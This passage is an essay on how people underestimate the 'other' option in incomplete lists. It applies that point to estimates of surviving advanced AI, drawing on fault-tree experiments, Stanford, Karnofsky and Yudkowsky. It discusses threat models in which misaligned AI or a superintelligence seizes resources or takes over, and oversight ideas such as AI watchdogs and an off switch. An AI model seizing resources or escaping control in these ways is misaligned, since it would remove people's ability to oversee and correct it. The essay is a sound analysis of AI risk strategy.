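People are bad at judging what a list leaves out. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested this with a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Some people saw a version without three of the named branches. The instructions warned everyone that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility. Each person estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

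Someone who noticed what was missing from the tree would have added its share to "other". In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) used the estimates of people who saw the full tree to work out what the answers should have been, then compared these with the answers people gave.

| Who answered | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have been | What people answered |
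|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 8% | 47% | 14% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 8% | 61% | 23% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6% | 44% | 22% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years' experience. Slovic and colleagues thought they were almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students, but by these figures the mechanics moved 41 per cent of the missing share to "other" and the students only 16 per cent. The difference may be due to chance, since there were only 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other. However, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about a subject made smaller errors, though they still did not correct fully for what was missing.

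Psychologists disagree about the cause. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* tested three explanations and attributed the effect mainly to memory, because an unlisted problem is harder to bring to mind. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* suggests instead that people start by dividing the probability equally among the categories they see, then adjust too little. An equal split gives "other" 14 per cent on the full tree and 25 per cent on the shortened ones. A later replication, *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, found evidence for a related effect, but it depended on context more than expected.

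The second explanation means that the probability given to a catch-all can also be too high. Without drawing on any knowledge about AI, someone who compares a coalition, one alternative and "something else" would start by giving "something else" 33 per cent, while someone who lists nine plans besides "something else" would start with 10 per cent.

In the car experiments, the researchers knew what was missing from the list because they had removed it. Nobody has a complete list of the ways to survive advanced AI, so nobody can work out how much probability to give "other". The experiments are a good reason to distrust a low probability for "other" that rests only on a feeling that the list looks complete, but they don't show what the probability should be.

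### Theories nobody had thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that even the best scientists have had this problem. Votsis's review summarises the book as arguing that scientists throughout history have failed to think of theories that the available evidence supported about as well as the ones they accepted. Charles Darwin, one of Stanford's cases, thought that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and carry the parent's traits to the child. He missed the possibility that parent and child are alike because both grew from the same inherited material.

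Stanford concludes that choosing a theory by eliminating its rivals is reliable only when scientists have good reason to think they have considered all the likely theories, and that in fundamental science they usually lack such a reason. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, quotes the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who had asked a century earlier, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?"

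*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) argues that the history Stanford cites does not show that any particular field has plausible theories no one has thought of yet. But it accepts that people who believe current theories need evidence that such alternatives are unlikely to exist. By the same standard, someone who says that only a coalition could save humanity needs a reason to think the list of alternatives is nearly complete.

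Stanford's argument about theories applies only partly to events. If every proposed theory of heredity is false, the true one must be among those that nobody has proposed. But if every listed way of surviving AI fails, there may be no other way. So even if the list is very incomplete, the probability that an unlisted way would work could still be small. A process that saves people also has to happen before the disaster, whereas a true theory stays true however long scientists take to find it.

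On the other hand, events are harder to list than theories because they depend on inventions and decisions that nobody has made yet. They can also save people who did not foresee them. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population would always press against the food supply. He did not foresee artificial fertiliser, or that people would have smaller families as they grew richer. Russell similarly overlooked mutual deterrence in 1948.

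Examples of unforeseen processes averting disaster are easy to find among societies that survived. The Norse settlers of Greenland were also in growing difficulty in the fourteenth century, but no unforeseen process saved their settlements. Without a fair sample of societies that were saved and societies that were not, we cannot use history to estimate how likely an unforeseen process is to suffice.

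### Dangers nobody has listed

Catastrophes can also happen in ways that nobody has thought of. Slovic and colleagues report that critics of nuclear safety studies worried about such omissions, because leaving out a path to disaster makes a reactor look safer than it is. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together. A single event may similarly disable several of the safeguards meant to protect people from AI.

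Suppose unlisted dangers would destroy humanity in a quarter of the futures in which it would otherwise survive. In the earlier example, the chance of survival would fall from 40 to 30 per cent. If these dangers threatened every saving process equally, the coalition would still account for a quarter of the chance of survival. Unknown dangers are therefore a reason for pessimism, but they strengthen the case for a coalition only if it would cope with surprises better than the alternatives. A coalition that had halted AI development might do so, since fewer new systems would appear, but one racing to build superintelligence probably would not.

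A more practical objection is that nobody can work on an unspecified process, whereas a government can hire inspectors or pay for alignment research. People who rely on a vague hope can also skip the step at which a plan would fail, which was Yudkowsky's complaint about Critch's AI immune system. If a plan needs three independent lucky breaks, each with a 20 per cent chance, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of working.

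However, Yudkowsky also allows for an unforeseen solution. In 2021 remarks collected in *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity*, he could not see a way out "through hard work alone" but thought people could hope and prepare for an "unknown miracle", meaning a development that would prove part of his picture of the world wrong. He does not expect one, because he thinks most surprises in very difficult projects make things worse.

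His demand for detail is fair to anyone who offers a plan, but less fair to someone who only doubts that the list is complete. A person can see that a detective has overlooked suspects without knowing who committed the crime.

### Luck and modest effort

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is more hopeful. In "Success without dignity" (2023) he put humanity's chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10 per cent, even if the small field working on the danger barely grew and had no surprising insights. He considered luck a reasonable default assumption, because a takeover is a fairly specific event and people who are sure of it need strong arguments. MIRI, which expects almost any goal to give a superintelligence a reason to seize resources, could answer that continued human control is the more specific outcome.

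Karnofsky described how luck might be enough. AI of roughly human ability might turn out to be easy to align, partly because a model that has learned from human writing may already have a good idea of what its supervisors want. Developers could add simple checks, such as AI "watchdogs" trained to argue that other AIs are dangerous. The resulting AIs might then do one of three things:

- find a cheap method of alignment that everyone adopts;
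- produce such a clear demonstration of danger that governments impose strict rules;
- repair security holes so well that even a very capable AI could be contained.

Any of these might leave aligned AIs far outnumbering misaligned ones, and they could use their numbers to keep it that way.

Part of this account is out of date. In 2023 developers trained models mostly on human text, with only a little reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. Karnofsky guessed that the balance would shift in a more dangerous direction, toward more reinforcement learning, and it has.

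Karnofsky also took three objections seriously: AI might improve too fast for people to learn from human-level systems, even those systems might need dangerous ambitions to be useful, and a few misaligned AIs might be able to destroy a world full of aligned ones. He thought each less than 50 per cent likely to be right. But if each had an independent 40 per cent chance of being right, and any one of them would be fatal, humanity's survival would depend on all three being wrong, which has only a 22 per cent chance. This is consistent with his estimate of "more than 10 per cent".

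Most of his lucky breaks are versions of alignment, oversight or many AIs, which are already on the list. His argument therefore mainly supports giving the listed alternatives more than 10 per cent, and only partly supports a large catch-all. Either change would reduce the coalition's share of survival.

Karnofsky also thinks that most human successes look chaotic from close up, and mentions the eradication of smallpox. The original plan in West Africa was to vaccinate almost everyone. In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor in eastern Nigeria, had too little vaccine for that, so he traced each case and vaccinated the people around it. This stopped the outbreak, and other teams later adopted the method. The solution was unexpected, but the people who found it already had some vaccine, trained staff and reports of new cases. If AI is similar, ordinary work on safety may make an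 unforeseen solution more likely.

### How people survived and what they should try

If a hiker lost in the mountains gets home, the most likely explanation may be that a stranger found her. That doesn't mean she should do nothing. She could blow a whistle to help anyone nearby find her. Climbing down a cliff might also get her home, but it could put her where nobody would look.

People often confuse the question of how humanity will have survived AI, if it does, with the question of what anyone should do now. The coalition's share of the total chance of survival answers only the first question. What to do now depends on how much each action would change that total, so a coalition could be well worth building even if it accounted for only a quarter of the chance of survival.

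Suppose the coalition has its 10 per cent chance only if governments try to build it. If trying has no effect on the other processes, it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival, however large the catch-all is. But trying might provoke a war, speed up a race or put a tyrant in power. Suppose it halves the other processes' chances of success. Without a catch-all, the chance of survival rises from 10 to 15 per cent. With a catch-all of 20 per cent, it falls from 30 to 25 per cent. In this example, someone who ignored the catch-all would support a policy that made extinction more likely.

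*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* compares humanity to a card player who is losing but watches for the few cards, or "outs", that could still win the game. Unlike the player, who knows what is in her deck, humanity doesn't know what outs the future of AI holds. A commenter on the post warned readers not to assume that the outs they know of are a large part of the total. Someone who stakes everything on one known out may ruin others without noticing.

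The catch-all is therefore a reason to prefer steps that people can reverse, such as the "Off Switch" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Countries would develop the ability to monitor and restrict dangerous AI, which might later lead to a global halt. If a better solution appeared first, they would not have to use that ability. Governments may not want to give up their new surveillance powers, so the step is not perfectly reversible, but it would still be easier to undo than a war with China or a world in which one government controlled the only superintelligence.

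Doing nothing can also be irreversible. If MIRI is right, a laboratory that finished a superintelligence would end every other possibility, foreseen or not. A temporary halt would give unforeseen processes more time to appear. If a sufficient process had a 2 per cent chance of appearing each year, the chance of it appearing would be 18 per cent over ten years and 64 per cent over fifty. These figures assume that the halt leaves people free to research, argue and organise, since a coalition that suppressed its critics might suppress whoever would have found the solution.

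The catch-all matters less when time is short. If its chance is 2 per cent each year and only two years are left, its total chance is about 4 per cent instead of 20. Trying to build the coalition would then raise the chance of survival from 14 to 17 per cent, even if it halved the other processes' chances.
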